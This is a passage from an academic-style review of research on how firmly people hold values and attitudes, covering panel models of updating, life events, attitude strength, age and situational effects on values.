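In the active updating model, a person starts from their previous answer and adjusts it in response to whatever has happened since. The adjusted answer then becomes the new starting point. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline that they formed before the surveys began. Events push their answers above or below it for a while, but the baseline doesn't move. With *y* for an answer, *U* for the baseline and *v* for whatever is new at the time, the models are:

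- Active updating: *y*(now) = *y*(last time) + *v*
- Settled dispositions: *y*(now) = *U* + *v*

A woman might rate the importance of tradition at 4 in the first survey and 8 in the second. If she is an active updater, the best guess for the third survey is 8, and her first answer doesn't improve that guess. If she has a settled disposition, her two answers are equally good evidence of her baseline, so the best guess is their average, 6.

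Kiley and Vaisey put both predictions into one equation:

expected third answer = *α* + *φβ* × (second answer) + (1 − *φ*)*β* × (first answer)

Here *α* is a constant, and *β* measures how well the earlier answers together predict the third. The test depends on *φ*, the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. It should be 0.5 if everyone has a settled disposition, and it approaches 1 if people update and the survey measures their answers without much error.

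They estimated *φ* for 183 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using answers from people surveyed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. For 75 questions, the model with *φ* fixed at 0.5 was better, meaning there was no sign of updating. Most estimates were between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all 257 had settled dispositions, about half, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, fewer than 1 per cent of the sample, had changed their minds for good.

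That probably underestimates how many people really changed their minds, because half of them would have been among the 129 anyway. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 had split evenly, 147 would have kept the new answer. Even so, 37 is under 2 per cent of the sample, and this question showed more updating than three-quarters of the others.

There were exceptions. People did update on gay rights, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. The highest *φ* was for confidence in the executive branch of government, measured in the only panel in which the presidency changed hands between the first two surveys. Those people may have been applying the same standards to a different president. Changes of political party also persisted more than changes in how liberal or conservative people called themselves, perhaps because joining a party is a public act.

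The method has several limitations. Measurement error pushes *φ* towards 0.5, which makes dispositions look more settled than they are. The constant absorbs any shift that the whole population makes together, so *φ* would not have changed if every American had become a little more worried about security. Four years is also a short period, in which few people marry, have a child and change careers. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, points out that longer panels have found changes after events such as major family and career transitions, and proposes a model in which early experience has lasting effects but later change remains possible.

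Kiley and Vaisey's questions were also about attitudes and behaviour, not values, but the figures for values allow a rough check. If people updated their values at a steady rate, and did not grow steadily more different from one another, correlations would keep shrinking by the same proportion. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 in two years is a loss of one third, and at that rate the correlation would be about 0.08 after twelve years. Leijen and colleagues found 0.44. The comparison is crude because the figures come from different people and questionnaires, but the gap is large. It suggests either that something keeps many people's values near a baseline for a long time, or that a minority change a great deal and everyone else hardly changes.

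### When life changes

Even if values have a baseline, a big enough change of circumstances might move it. Bardi, Lee and colleagues gave their Australian adults a checklist of events from the previous two years, scored from 20 points for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with higher scores had changed their values more, but the correlation was only 0.25, so events accounted for about 6 per cent of the differences in how much people changed, and age mattered less. But *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014), a nine-year study of middle-aged adults, found that life events were unrelated to changes in their values.

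*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 35 studies. Values changed by 0.23 to 0.32 standard deviations with education, depending on the region of Schwartz's circle, and by 0.20 to 0.22 with emigration. But they changed by 0.28 to 0.46 with the passing of time alone, so it is hard to attribute much of the change to the events. The effects of time and education are positive in all four regions, but opposite regions can't all gain priority at once, so the figures probably measure the size of changes regardless of direction. An average of that kind is above zero even when the changes are due only to chance.

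**Entering a profession.** People who train for a profession often have values that suit it. They may have chosen it because of their values, which psychologists call self-selection, or the training may have changed them, which is socialisation. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions*, separated the two by measuring values at the start of a transition and again later. They studied new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new situation early on. For the recruits and students, then, there was little change that could later have reversed. (A recruit could have begun to think like a police officer while preparing the application, which a survey at the start of training would miss.)

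**Migration.** Socialisation was clearest among the Polish migrants, whose lives had changed in the most ways at once. Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo studied Ingrian Finns both before and after they moved from Russia to Finland, and found that security had become more important to them. Kendal and Raymond, in *Understanding pathways to shifting people's values over time*, connect this change to migrants' changed needs. In a 2013 follow-up, *Rebound effect in personal values*, the same team of Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo reported that the migrants' values had moved back towards their earlier levels.

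For *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2022) surveyed Australian adults before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the pandemic began, conservation values became more important to them and openness to change became less important. The surveys ended before the pandemic did, so they can't show whether people's values went back afterward.

Bardi, Lee and colleagues describe a study which found that security became more important to young people in Finland after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then returned to its previous level. They note that the study compared different groups of people at different times, so it shows only a change in the average.

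The evidence on war is thinner. Pop and David found their largest effect, a change of 0.94 standard deviations in conservation values, after war or terrorist attacks, but it rests on three samples. They report a standard error of 5.847 and attribute its size to the small samples. That figure is almost certainly a misprint, because it is identical to the test statistic in the same row. The variance they report implies a standard error of about 0.16, so the estimate is more precise than they thought. However, it compares only one measurement before the events with one after, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

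### Is it the person or the surroundings?

When security became less important to young Finns again, the world around them had also calmed down. They may have returned to a baseline of their own, or their values may simply have followed the level of danger, which is how Bardi, Lee and colleagues explain it. The Ingrian Finns' values moved back although they had not gone home, which seems to be stronger evidence for a baseline, but their need for security may have fallen too. The first months in a new country are probably the most insecure, and by the follow-up many of them had presumably found work and somewhere to live.

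Kiley and Vaisey's test can't settle this either. Someone whose job, church and friends stay the same for four years will give answers that fluctuate around a fixed baseline, even if the baseline depends entirely on those three things. Their own explanation of the exceptions suggests this kind of dependence, since a person who starts going to church makes friends there, and the friends make the person more likely to keep going.

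If steady surroundings keep values steady, the values of people with uneventful lives should change less. Bardi, Lee and colleagues found this pattern in the half of their Australian sample with fewer life events. Correlations over two years ranged from 0.36 to 0.68 in this half, compared with 0.26 to 0.58 in the whole sample. The difference is modest, and changes in values may cause life events instead, since a person whose priorities are shifting is more likely to leave a job or a marriage.

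People also use their values to choose many of their surroundings. Suppose a woman who cares about security joins the police at 22. She spends her working life with colleagues who care about it too, and perhaps marries one of them. At 50 she still ranks security first. A survey would record a very stable value, but it could not show whether that value would have lasted among people who thought her timid. It lasted partly because she had used it to choose the people around her.

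The same sorting can make a place's values appear to change even when no individual's values have. Kendal and Raymond describe rural parts of Australia where farmers are giving way to newcomers who moved for the lifestyle and care more about protecting nature. Surveys there would show average concern for nature rising even if no farmer or newcomer had changed their views.

To find out how much of a value's stability comes from the person and how much from their surroundings, researchers would need to study people who entered new surroundings by chance rather than by choice. Conscripts picked by lottery would be suitable if someone had surveyed them before they served and kept surveying them for years after they came home.

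## Why is the same value held more firmly by one person than by another?

Nora and Paul spent the same month in the same dishonest office, and only Nora still ranked honesty first at the end, so their surroundings can't be the whole explanation. They probably held the value differently from the start. Psychologists look for such differences by measuring a property of people's attitudes, such as certainty, and checking whether it predicts whose attitudes last or resist attempts to change them.

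### What could make a person harder to move

The table covers nine properties. The last column gives mechanisms that researchers have proposed or that follow naturally from the definition.

| Property | How researchers measure it | How it could affect resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Ask how much the person cares about the issue | People who care seek out information and have a motive to defend their view |
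| Certainty | Ask how sure the person is that their view is correct | People who feel sure expect to learn little from an opposing message, so they ignore it |
| Knowledge | Ask how well informed the person feels, or set a quiz | Knowledge supplies counterarguments |
| Amount of thought | Ask how much thought the person has given the matter, or have them list their thoughts | The person has already met some of the objections |
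| Accessibility | Time how quickly the person answers | The view comes to mind soon enough to affect what the person does |
| Ambivalence | Ask how conflicted the person feels, or compare their good and bad reactions | The person already accepts part of the opposing case, which lowers resistance |
| Moral conviction | Ask how far the view reflects the person's core beliefs about right and wrong | The view feels like a fact, and giving it up would bring guilt |
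| Basis in emotion | Test whether feelings or beliefs better predict the view, or ask | Factual arguments may leave the feeling as it was |
| Link to identity | Ask how far the view reflects the kind of person they are | Giving up the view means revising one's picture of oneself |

People's beliefs about their own attitudes can affect how firmly they hold those attitudes, even when the beliefs are false. Barden and Petty (2008) had students read arguments for a new university internet policy, then take either an easy or a very hard quiz on them. They told the students that their scores showed how much they had thought about the policy. Students who took the easy quiz believed they had thought more about it, though they had not. They also became more certain of their attitude and more willing to act on it. Nora may stand by honesty partly because she believes she has thought it through.

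### Which property predicts best?

Researchers have rarely measured many of these properties in the same people, which makes the properties hard to compare. In *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*, Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022) measured eight predictors in 477 British adults, whom they surveyed three times, a month apart, starting in December 2020. Participants rated six behaviours that the World Health Organization recommended for protection against COVID-19, such as wearing a face covering and sanitising one's hands. They rated each behaviour on six seven-point scales, for example from useless to useful, and again a month later. The researchers combined four indicators of how much the ratings had changed and used the result to divide the attitudes into a more stable half and a less stable half.

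Three of the predictors concerned mixed reactions. Felt ambivalence is how conflicted people say they are. Inconsistency is the gap between how good people think a behaviour is and how pleasant they find it. Potential ambivalence occurs when one of those judgments is positive and the other is negative, as when someone finds masks useful but unpleasant.

The figures below are odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means each extra point on the scale doubled the odds that the attitude was in the more stable half, and a ratio below 1 means the odds fell with each extra point.

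| Predictor | On its own | With the other seven held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 2.08 | 1.43 |
| Moral basis | 2.09 | 1.24 |
| Certainty | 2.25 | 1.23 |
| Knowledge (self-rated) | 1.78 | 1.17 |
| Amount of thought (self-rated) | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.98 (not significant) |
| Felt ambivalence | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Inconsistency | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Potential ambivalence (present or absent) | 0.25 | 0.77 (not significant) |

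Conner and colleagues conclude that importance is the dominant predictor. Certainty has a higher ratio on its own, but importance ratings were more spread out, so a one-point difference in importance was more common. If we compare differences of one standard deviation instead, importance has the higher ratio in both columns. With the other predictors held constant, its ratio is about 1.66, against 1.24 for certainty.

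Of the eight factors, importance also strengthened the link between attitudes and behaviour the most. People's attitude towards a behaviour significantly predicted whether they fully complied over the next month if they attached great importance to the behaviour, but not if they attached little. Importance was the only factor that still strengthened this link after the researchers accounted for the other seven and for stability.

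Part of importance's lead as a predictor of stability, however, may come from people at the top of the scale staying there. The average attitude was already 6.1 out of 7, and people who considered a behaviour important nearly always approved of it (the two ratings correlated at 0.78). Someone who gives everything the top score and does the same a month later counts as perfectly stable. The study's models of stability did not control for how favourable the attitude was, although favourability correlated with stability slightly more than importance did (0.49 against 0.42). The study also measured only whether attitudes lasted, not whether they would withstand deliberate attempts to change them.

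Importance has predicted stability less well in other research. Luttrell and Togans measured students' attitudes to topics such as fast food, coffee, gambling and gun control. In two of their studies, when they held the other properties constant, students' ratings were less consistent over time for topics that were more important to them. Conner and colleagues doubt that their ranking applies to every kind of attitude, and this result seems a good reason to agree.

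### Does it help to see the matter as moral?

Moral conviction is the sense that one's position on an issue is a matter of right and wrong, not of taste or convention. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* that researchers should ask people whether they see an issue in moral terms, because people disagree about which issues are moral. For example, one vegetarian may think raising animals for meat is wrong, while another may just dislike the taste.

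People treat their moral convictions much like facts. Skitka and colleagues report that, in an analysis of 21 issues, moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with thinking one's position is objectively true and at 0.44 with thinking it applies everywhere. This would explain why people with strong moral convictions resist social pressure. If I believe torture is wrong the way I believe Paris is in France, and I learn that four classmates disagree, I will conclude only that they are mistaken.

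Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, tested this on 163 psychology students who opposed using techniques such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. Each student sat at a computer, believing they would soon discuss the issue with four other students, who did not actually exist. The four opinions appeared on the screen one by one, and then the student had to share their own. Some students saw all four support torture, while others saw one of the four slightly oppose it. Afterwards the students gave their opinion again in private.

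On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), the students' average position moved from −2.28 before the experiment to −0.20 in front of the group and −0.23 in private. In front of the group, 80 per cent expressed less opposition than they had at first. Students with stronger moral conviction kept more of their opposition, even after the researchers accounted for certainty, importance and religious conviction.

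Moral conviction gave only modest protection, though. It correlated at −0.21 with the support for torture that students expressed to the group, about the same as having a single half-hearted ally (−0.22). The students' average moral conviction was 3.7 out of 5, so many who saw torture as a moral issue still gave way within minutes.

The figures probably overstate how much the students gave way to pressure. The researchers included only students who had opposed torture in the first survey, and some would have given milder answers the second time even without pressure. No comparison group answered without seeing other opinions, so we can't tell how many. The students may also have felt some pressure when answering privately, since they still expected to meet the group.

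People who see an issue as moral might also differ from others in ways that nobody measured. Luttrell, Petty and colleagues (2016), in *Making It Moral*, avoided this problem by leading some participants to believe that an attitude they already held was based on morality, and others that it was based on something else. The first group then changed their attitudes less in response to a persuasive message, and differences in certainty or importance did not explain this.

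A moral conviction that an experimenter creates in minutes might fade just as fast, so Luttrell and Togans checked whether moral conviction predicts stability outside the laboratory, in five studies with 1,395 people and 19 topics. The interval between surveys ranged from two days to two months. When they pooled the results, people's first rating predicted their second with a coefficient of 0.85 if they saw the attitude as strongly moral, and 0.73 if they didn't. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for the other properties they had measured.

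The effect is real but small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in later attitudes. It also varied by topic and was reversed for a few, such as coffee. It depended on whether the individual regarded the topic as moral, and whether most people did made no difference. But in a 2019 conference presentation, Brannon and Gawronski reported no relationship between moral conviction and resistance to arguments across several topics.

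### When firmer attitudes are easier to change

In three experiments, reported in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008) raised or lowered people's certainty about their attitudes. Greater certainty made people more resistant to persuasion if their reactions all pointed the same way, but less resistant if they were ambivalent. The researchers propose that certainty amplifies an attitude's main effect, whereas the usual view is that it strengthens any attitude.

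Suppose Paul thinks that lying is wrong but also that honest salespeople are naive. If something makes him more certain of this mixed attitude, he becomes more certain that both sides have merit. A colleague's argument for lying may then persuade him more easily than it would have before. Researchers who measure how certain he is, but not how conflicted he is, could wrongly conclude that he has become harder to persuade.

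A message can also succeed because it matches the source of an attitude's strength. Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty (2019), in *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, gave people arguments against their views on topics such as recycling. The practical argument was that recycling needs more trucks and so causes congestion, and the moral argument was that it releases fumes that harm pets. The more people saw their attitude as moral, the less the practical argument moved them and the more the moral argument did. The moral argument persuaded people with moralised attitudes more than those with practical ones.

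The same seems to be true of certainty. Confident people are usually harder to persuade than doubtful ones. Tormala, Rucker and Seger (2008) reversed this pattern by telling participants that the message was designed to promote confidence. One explanation is that people pay more attention to a message that fits their frame of mind, which makes the message more persuasive only if its arguments are good.

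Xu and Petty (2022) found a way to make people more open to an opposing message without needing to know why their attitude is strong. They gave people a message opposing their view on gun control. When the message presented only one side, people with more moralised attitudes were less open to it than people with less moralised attitudes. When it also acknowledged a strong argument for the reader's side, they were more open to it. The researchers attribute this to reciprocity, arguing that people who care deeply about a view appreciate an opponent who respects it. Acknowledging only a weak argument did not work.

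These results mean that an attitude's inertia depends on the kind of influence it faces. If the same is true of values, a manager who tells Nora that customers never check delivery dates probably won't sway her. He might have more success telling her that forty colleagues would lose their jobs if she gave honest dates. Mele's CIA agents similarly used a father's devotion to give him a reason to get rid of it.

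### Is strength one property or several?

The properties in the table tend to go together. In Conner and colleagues' data, certainty and importance correlated at 0.61, and importance and moral basis at 0.77. The second figure is high enough to raise doubt about whether the two questions measured different things, but the overlap may come largely from the wording. The question about moral basis asked whether the behaviour was morally the right thing to do, and nearly anyone in favour of masks would agree.

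Even so, the voting results suggested that "strength" covers several properties. Eaton and colleagues add that these properties have different causes. People attach importance to a policy when it affects their material interests, when it matters to people close to them, or when they connect it with their core values. What they know about it depends mainly on how much they follow the news. Certainty and accessibility, which is how quickly an attitude comes to mind, also have different causes. When people repeatedly expressed an attitude, it came to mind faster but they became no more certain of it. When they repeatedly received information about the issue, they became more certain but the attitude came to mind no faster.

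Importance and knowledge can have opposite effects. In one study that Eaton and colleagues describe, people read conflicting evidence about an issue. Those who considered the issue more important moved less towards a moderate position, while those who knew more about it moved more, although the result for knowledge was only marginally significant. A researcher who averaged the two into one strength score could give a passionate novice and a detached expert the same score, and so wrongly predict that they would react alike.

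### Age and general certainty

People may also differ in how firmly they hold attitudes in general, and age may be one reason. In *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, Visser and Krosnick found that survey respondents in early and late adulthood were more susceptible to attitude change than those in mid-life. The common assumption that people become more set in their ways as they get older is therefore true only up to a point.

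Earlier researchers had mostly compared how stable attitudes were at different ages. But young people's attitudes may change more because more happens to them, even if they are no easier to influence. Visser and Krosnick therefore tested the same influence on adults of all ages. They telephoned 1,511 Americans and asked whether the United States should intervene in an imaginary war, and then whether they would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite. Forty-six per cent said they would. According to the researchers' fitted equation, this share fell by about 15 percentage points between the ages of 18 and 62, then rose by 5 or 6 points by age 89.

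A survey of 1,113 people in the San Francisco Bay area, which used counterarguments on racial policy, showed a similar curve. In both surveys, some people may have said they would change their minds just to please the interviewer. In a third survey, Visser and Krosnick asked 505 people in Ohio for their opinion of global warming, either before or after questions that made them think about its possible consequences. This survey presented no opposing view. Thinking about the consequences made opinions more negative, especially among the youngest and oldest people.

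In separate national surveys, the importance people attached to their views, their certainty and their self-rated knowledge were all highest in mid-life. Importance peaked between about 45 and 50 and began to fall after 65. These properties could explain why middle-aged people are harder to influence, though no survey measured both the properties and how people responded to influence. Visser and Krosnick suggest that older people may also lose friends who shared their views. Eaton and colleagues describe experiments that support the idea that such friends matter. Students placed in like-minded online groups later resisted an opposing message better than students in mixed groups.

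People don't seem to know that they become easier to persuade late in life. The older respondents were, the less likely they thought they were to change their opinions. An 80-year-old who says nobody could change her mind may be easier to persuade than her 50-year-old son.

The age differences were small, and some may reflect differences between generations, because Visser and Krosnick did not follow anyone over time. The issues were also political, and someone who retires and loses interest in politics may care as much as ever about family or religion. Milfont and colleagues found a similar peak in the stability of values at about 50, but only for women's conservation values.

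Some people tend to be more certain of their opinions than others, whatever the subject. DeMarree, Petty and colleagues, in *Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty*, found this in five studies with a total of 106,050 people. A person's certainty about one set of things predicted their certainty about unrelated things, including ones they had only just formed an opinion on. The tendency was fairly stable over time. It also predicted how closely people's attitudes matched their intentions and the recent behavior they reported.

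If Nora says she is completely certain about honesty, her answer may mostly reflect a general tendency to feel certain. She might be just as certain about chess and Mexican food. To find out whether honesty is special to her, the firm would have to compare her certainty about it with her certainty about other things. A general tendency to feel certain need not make her hard to influence on every subject. If Clarkson and colleagues are right, it would make her easier to influence on subjects she is ambivalent about.

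### How much of this applies to values?

The experiments described in this section concerned attitudes to things such as torture and recycling, and none tried to change a value. Some of the mechanisms should work for values too, because they don't depend on how broad the subject is. For example, a person who feels torn about something has already accepted part of the case against it, whether that thing is masks or tradition.

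Importance has the best direct evidence, but that evidence is mixed. Lake and colleagues found that importance was associated with stability for most values but not for benevolence. Knowledge and thought may matter less for values than for policies, because many people have never needed arguments for their values (see "Can outside influence change a value, and does the change last?"). Moral conviction is probably little help in predicting who will hold on to honesty, since nearly everyone considers honesty a moral matter. It might be more useful for security or achievement, which some people see in moral terms and others don't. Moral conviction also doesn't show that someone would refuse every trade-off.

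Two of the explanations for why people hold an attitude firmly refer to their values, so they are harder to apply to values themselves. An attitude becomes important to someone partly because they connect it with their core values, and researchers measure moral conviction with standard questions about how far an attitude reflects a person's core moral beliefs. If Nora firmly opposes lying about delivery dates, that may be because she values honesty. We can't explain why she values honesty so firmly in the same way unless a further value supports it, and then we would have to explain why she holds that value firmly.

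## Does a value hold equally firmly in every situation?

People often act on a value in one place and neglect it in another. *The Influence of Activating Environmental Values on Recycling Attitudes and Recycling Intentions* (Hendriks, 2020) describes research showing that members of environmental organisations tend to behave in less environmentally friendly ways on holiday than at home. Suppose Joanna belongs to such an organisation and sorts her rubbish carefully at home, but throws her bottles into the general bin at a hotel. Has her value weakened?

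Perhaps she isn't thinking about the environment, so nothing has activated the value. Perhaps she is thinking about it but cares more about resting this week. Or perhaps the hotel doesn't recycle, so the value can't affect what she does with her bottles. The table shows how an observer could distinguish these explanations.

| What the situation does | What Joanna would say at the hotel | What would make her recycle again |
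|---|---|---|
| Fails to activate the value | That the environment matters to her as much as ever | A reminder |
| Reorders her priorities for a while | That it matters less to her this week | Going home |
| Blocks the value from affecting action | That it matters to her as much as ever | A recycling bin |

Joanna's priorities have changed only in the case of temporary reordering. In the other two cases, she holds the value as firmly as at home, although an observer who saw only the bin would not know it.

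### Bringing a value to mind

Verplanken and Holland (2002), in *Motivated Decision Making*, tested value activation in six studies. Some used priming, which means exposing people to something related to a value so that the value comes to mind. Priming environmental values led participants to pay more attention to environmental information, give it more weight, and choose more environmentally friendly products, but only if those values were central to how they saw themselves.

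A value can be important to someone without being central. Heath (2004), in *Investigation of Dynamic Value Hierarchy in Environmental Issues*, points out that people can adopt a value as a social norm without making it part of their self-image. Such people might rate the environment as highly as Joanna does, but a reminder at the hotel would affect them less.

Central values can also influence people without a direct reminder. Verplanken and Holland found that focusing people on themselves led them to donate in line with their altruistic values, if those values were central to them. According to Heath, the researchers did this with words such as "I" and "me". If thinking about oneself brings one's central values to mind, those values should come to mind in many situations otherwise unrelated to them.

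Which values come to mind may also depend on how people are thinking about themselves. In an experiment reported in *Different selves, different values* (Verplanken, Trafimow and colleagues, 2009), people who focused on themselves while taking in a set of values spontaneously grouped the individualistic ones separately from those concerned with relationships. A father who thinks of himself as a parent at breakfast and as a competitor at work may therefore have different values in mind in each setting.

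These results call for some caution because many well-known priming experiments from the same period have failed to replicate. In Hendriks's own experiment, for a master's thesis, 108 people in the Netherlands answered questions about recycling, some after rating photographs of landscapes and the others before. Seeing the photographs first made no significant difference to their attitudes or intentions.

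This is weak evidence against Verplanken and Holland, though. Hendriks told everyone at the start that the study was about the environment and recycling, which may have activated the value in both groups. The average attitude score was already 6.2 out of 7, so it had little room to rise. Hendriks also did not check whether the photographs affected people whose environmental values were central to them.

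### Does the order of values change with the issue?

Rokeach thought of a value system as one lasting ranking of values. In a 1996 chapter, the psychologists Clive Seligman and Albert Katz argued that people build different rankings for different issues. Heath recounts their example of someone who opposes capital punishment but supports a right to abortion. This person puts the sanctity of life first when considering capital punishment, but ranks a woman's freedom to choose above it when considering abortion.

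However, a single order could explain both verdicts in this example. A person could rank a woman's freedom to choose above the sanctity of life, and the sanctity of life above the state's power to punish, in both cases. They may also believe that a fetus doesn't have the same claim to life as a prisoner, which is a view about what the value covers, not how important it is.

Other evidence comes from measuring people's values before and after they consider an issue. Heath reports that Seligman and Katz had people write an essay on the issue between the two measurements. But Maio and Olson found that analysing one's reasons for a value can change it. If people rank their values differently after the essay, the new ranking may therefore not be the one they normally use for that issue.

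Ciuk (2011), in *Value System Stability in the Mass Public*, used a much smaller intervention in a survey of 1,250 Americans. One group read a sentence saying that some people believe the country needs to do a lot more to give everyone an equal opportunity to get ahead. Another group read a similar sentence about economic security, and a control group read neither. After a brief distraction, everyone either rated or ranked five values: freedom, equality, economic security, law and order, and moral traditionalism.

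The sentence about equality made people rate equality slightly lower, at an average of 4.26 out of 5 compared with 4.43 in the control group. They also ranked it about a quarter of a place lower, although this difference was statistically significant only after Ciuk controlled for characteristics such as age and party. The sentence about economic security had little effect on how people rated or ranked that value.

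Ciuk suggests that equality's rating could only go down because most people would have given it the top score. But this can't explain why equality also fell in the rankings, where it was near the bottom and had room to rise. Perhaps some readers took the sentence as a demand from one political side and reacted against it. In that case, the same reminder could strengthen a value's influence on one person and weaken it on another.

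Ciuk also argues that researchers disagree about stability partly because they measure it differently. Studies that find stable value systems often use rankings, while those that find change often use ratings. Since ratings can change without altering the order of a person's values, researchers who claim that a situation has reordered those values need to show that one has overtaken another.

### The environment against economic gain

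Heath tested the effects of different situations more systematically in two surveys of residents of Victoria, British Columbia. In the first, 225 people rated how important various values were to them in general, including protecting the environment and pursuing economic development. They then imagined writing to a politician about whether to allow mining exploration in a provincial park.

Heath gave each person eight versions of this scenario, which varied in whether mining would be in the person's own interest, whether people close to them supported it, and whether the economic gain or the environmental damage would come first. For each version, participants rated from 1 to 10 how important each value was in guiding the decision.

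The second survey, which 284 people returned, was about lifting a ban on offshore oil and gas development. Participants now had to imagine speaking at a public hearing in front of people close to them. Heath also varied the timing of the gain and the damage separately, which made sixteen versions. The table shows the average ratings in the most extreme versions.

| Situation | Importance of economic gain | Importance of protecting the environment |
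|---|---|---|
| Everything favours mining | 5.65 | 7.95 |
| Everything favours the park | 4.59 | 8.60 |
| Everything favours oil and gas | 6.31 | 8.25 |
| Everything favours keeping the ban | 4.37 | 9.12 |

The circumstances affected how much each value mattered, but on average they never reversed the order. Even when everything favoured development, participants rated the environment about two points higher. These are averages, so some individuals may have switched.

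Ratings also varied much more between people than within one person. In the first survey, the standard deviation of one person's environment ratings across the eight versions averaged about half a point, while the standard deviation between people in any single version was 1.6 to 2.1 points. The half-point figure probably understates how much a person varies in daily life, because anyone answering eight similar questions in a row may try to be consistent.

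In both surveys, self-interest also had less effect on the environment ratings of people who cared more about the environment in general. Part of this difference may come from people at the top of the scale staying there, as with the attitudes to COVID-19 precautions.

Self-interest had the clearest effect on people who endorsed neither value strongly. In the first survey, they were the only group whose environment ratings depended on self-interest or on what people close to them thought. This fits Valerie Braithwaite's earlier research on political values. As Heath describes it, people who endorsed neither of two competing values were the most likely to say their answer depended on the situation.

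People who endorsed both values strongly gave fairly steady environment ratings and seemed to be guided mainly by their concern for the environment. Heath had expected that they might feel torn and so pay close attention to the circumstances. Ranking one value above the other did not always make people steady. In the first survey, environment ratings varied more than twice as much among people who put economic development first as among those who put the environment first. In the second survey, the people who put economic development first also found the decision hardest. Heath suggests they may have felt some pressure to give a socially desirable answer.

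The second survey can't show which circumstances mattered most, because Heath's text and results table label some of the averages differently. The average that the text gives for immediate environmental damage is listed in the table under immediate economic gain, and the labels for two other factors don't match either. So it is unclear whether other people's opinions mattered more at the public hearing, as Heath concludes. The results for self-interest are the same in the text and the table.

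Only about 28 per cent of the questionnaires came back in each survey, and nothing was at stake for the people who answered. Heath describes Australian research on sharing scarce groundwater, where more was at stake. When a change in the rules threatened the livelihoods of people with licences to use the water, the principles of fairness they applied differed considerably from those they held in general. Similarly, Joanna might keep her priorities in an imaginary mining dispute but not in one where she could lose the house.

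### From one role or hour to the next

Researchers can also ask people how much a value matters to them in different parts of their lives. In *Value Differentiation in Adolescence*, Daniel and colleagues (2012) asked adolescents in Israel and Germany to rate their values in relation to their family, school and country. Ratings differed more between these contexts among older adolescents than among younger ones, and more among immigrants than among the majority.

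Immigrants often have to move between cultures that reward different things, which may explain their results. For years, a girl might consistently consider tradition very important with her grandparents and much less so at school. If a questionnaire asked only about tradition in general, her answer would fall somewhere in between, and it might depend on whether she filled it in at home or in class. She could then seem to hold the value loosely even though her priorities were firm in both places.

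In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues distinguish value traits, which guide a person over time, from value states, the goals that matter to a person in what they are doing at a particular moment. For a week, 374 mostly young adults received questions on their mobile devices seven times a day. They reported what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and how important various values were in it. Their reports covered 13,873 activities.

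When people were doing things by choice, their value states formed the same circle that Schwartz had found in questionnaires, so values that conflict in general also tend to conflict over short periods. But Skimina (2020), in *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*, reports that value states typically have a substantially different order of importance from value traits. States varied both between people and within the same person.

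Skimina gives the example of prayer. People who generally care more about tradition take part in religious practices more often, while caring more about benevolence makes no such difference. Yet when people are praying, benevolence towards those close to them matters more to them than at other times, perhaps because they are praying for their families. An activity can therefore activate a value that did not motivate the person to start it.

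A low value state doesn't necessarily mean that the person has lowered the value's priority. Someone who says benevolence is unimportant while repairing a bicycle probably means that it isn't relevant to the repair. To detect a change in priorities, researchers would need to study moments when two relevant values conflict, such as when a friend calls for help during the repair.

### When the situation decides

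In some situations, people's values have little effect on how they act. Daring and cautious drivers both stop at a red light, so an observer can hardly tell them apart. At a yellow light, the daring ones speed up and the cautious ones brake. Psychologists call the red light a strong situation, because it gives clear signals about how to behave, and the yellow light a weak one.

Workplace researchers distinguish four features that can make a situation strong: clear signals, signals that agree with one another, limits on what people can do, and serious consequences for a wrong choice. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio found that conscientiousness predicted performance better in occupations with typically weaker situations.

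Suppose Nora and Paul's employer starts dismissing anyone who gives customers honest delivery dates, and 90 per cent of staff who value honesty would now lie, along with 95 per cent of those who don't. If half the staff value honesty, the chance that a particular liar does is 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49 per cent. We would therefore learn almost nothing about someone's values by catching them in a lie. We would learn more if they told the truth, because the chance that they value honesty would then be 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05), or about 67 per cent.

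However, if nine out of ten people who value honesty lie when their jobs are at risk, their lies still show that few of them hold the value firmly enough to act on it under that threat.

### Do people have stable character at all?

Two American philosophers, Gilbert Harman and John Doris, drew a more radical conclusion from experiments on behaviour. Harman set out the case in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), and Doris did so at greater length in *Lack of Character* (2002). Their situationist argument runs roughly as follows:

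1. If people have character traits such as honesty or compassion, as we ordinarily understand them, they will act accordingly across the many different situations that call for them.
2. In experiments, seemingly trivial features of the situation strongly affect whether people do so.
3. Most people therefore do not behave consistently enough to have such traits.
4. So when we explain what people do by their character, we are usually mistaken.

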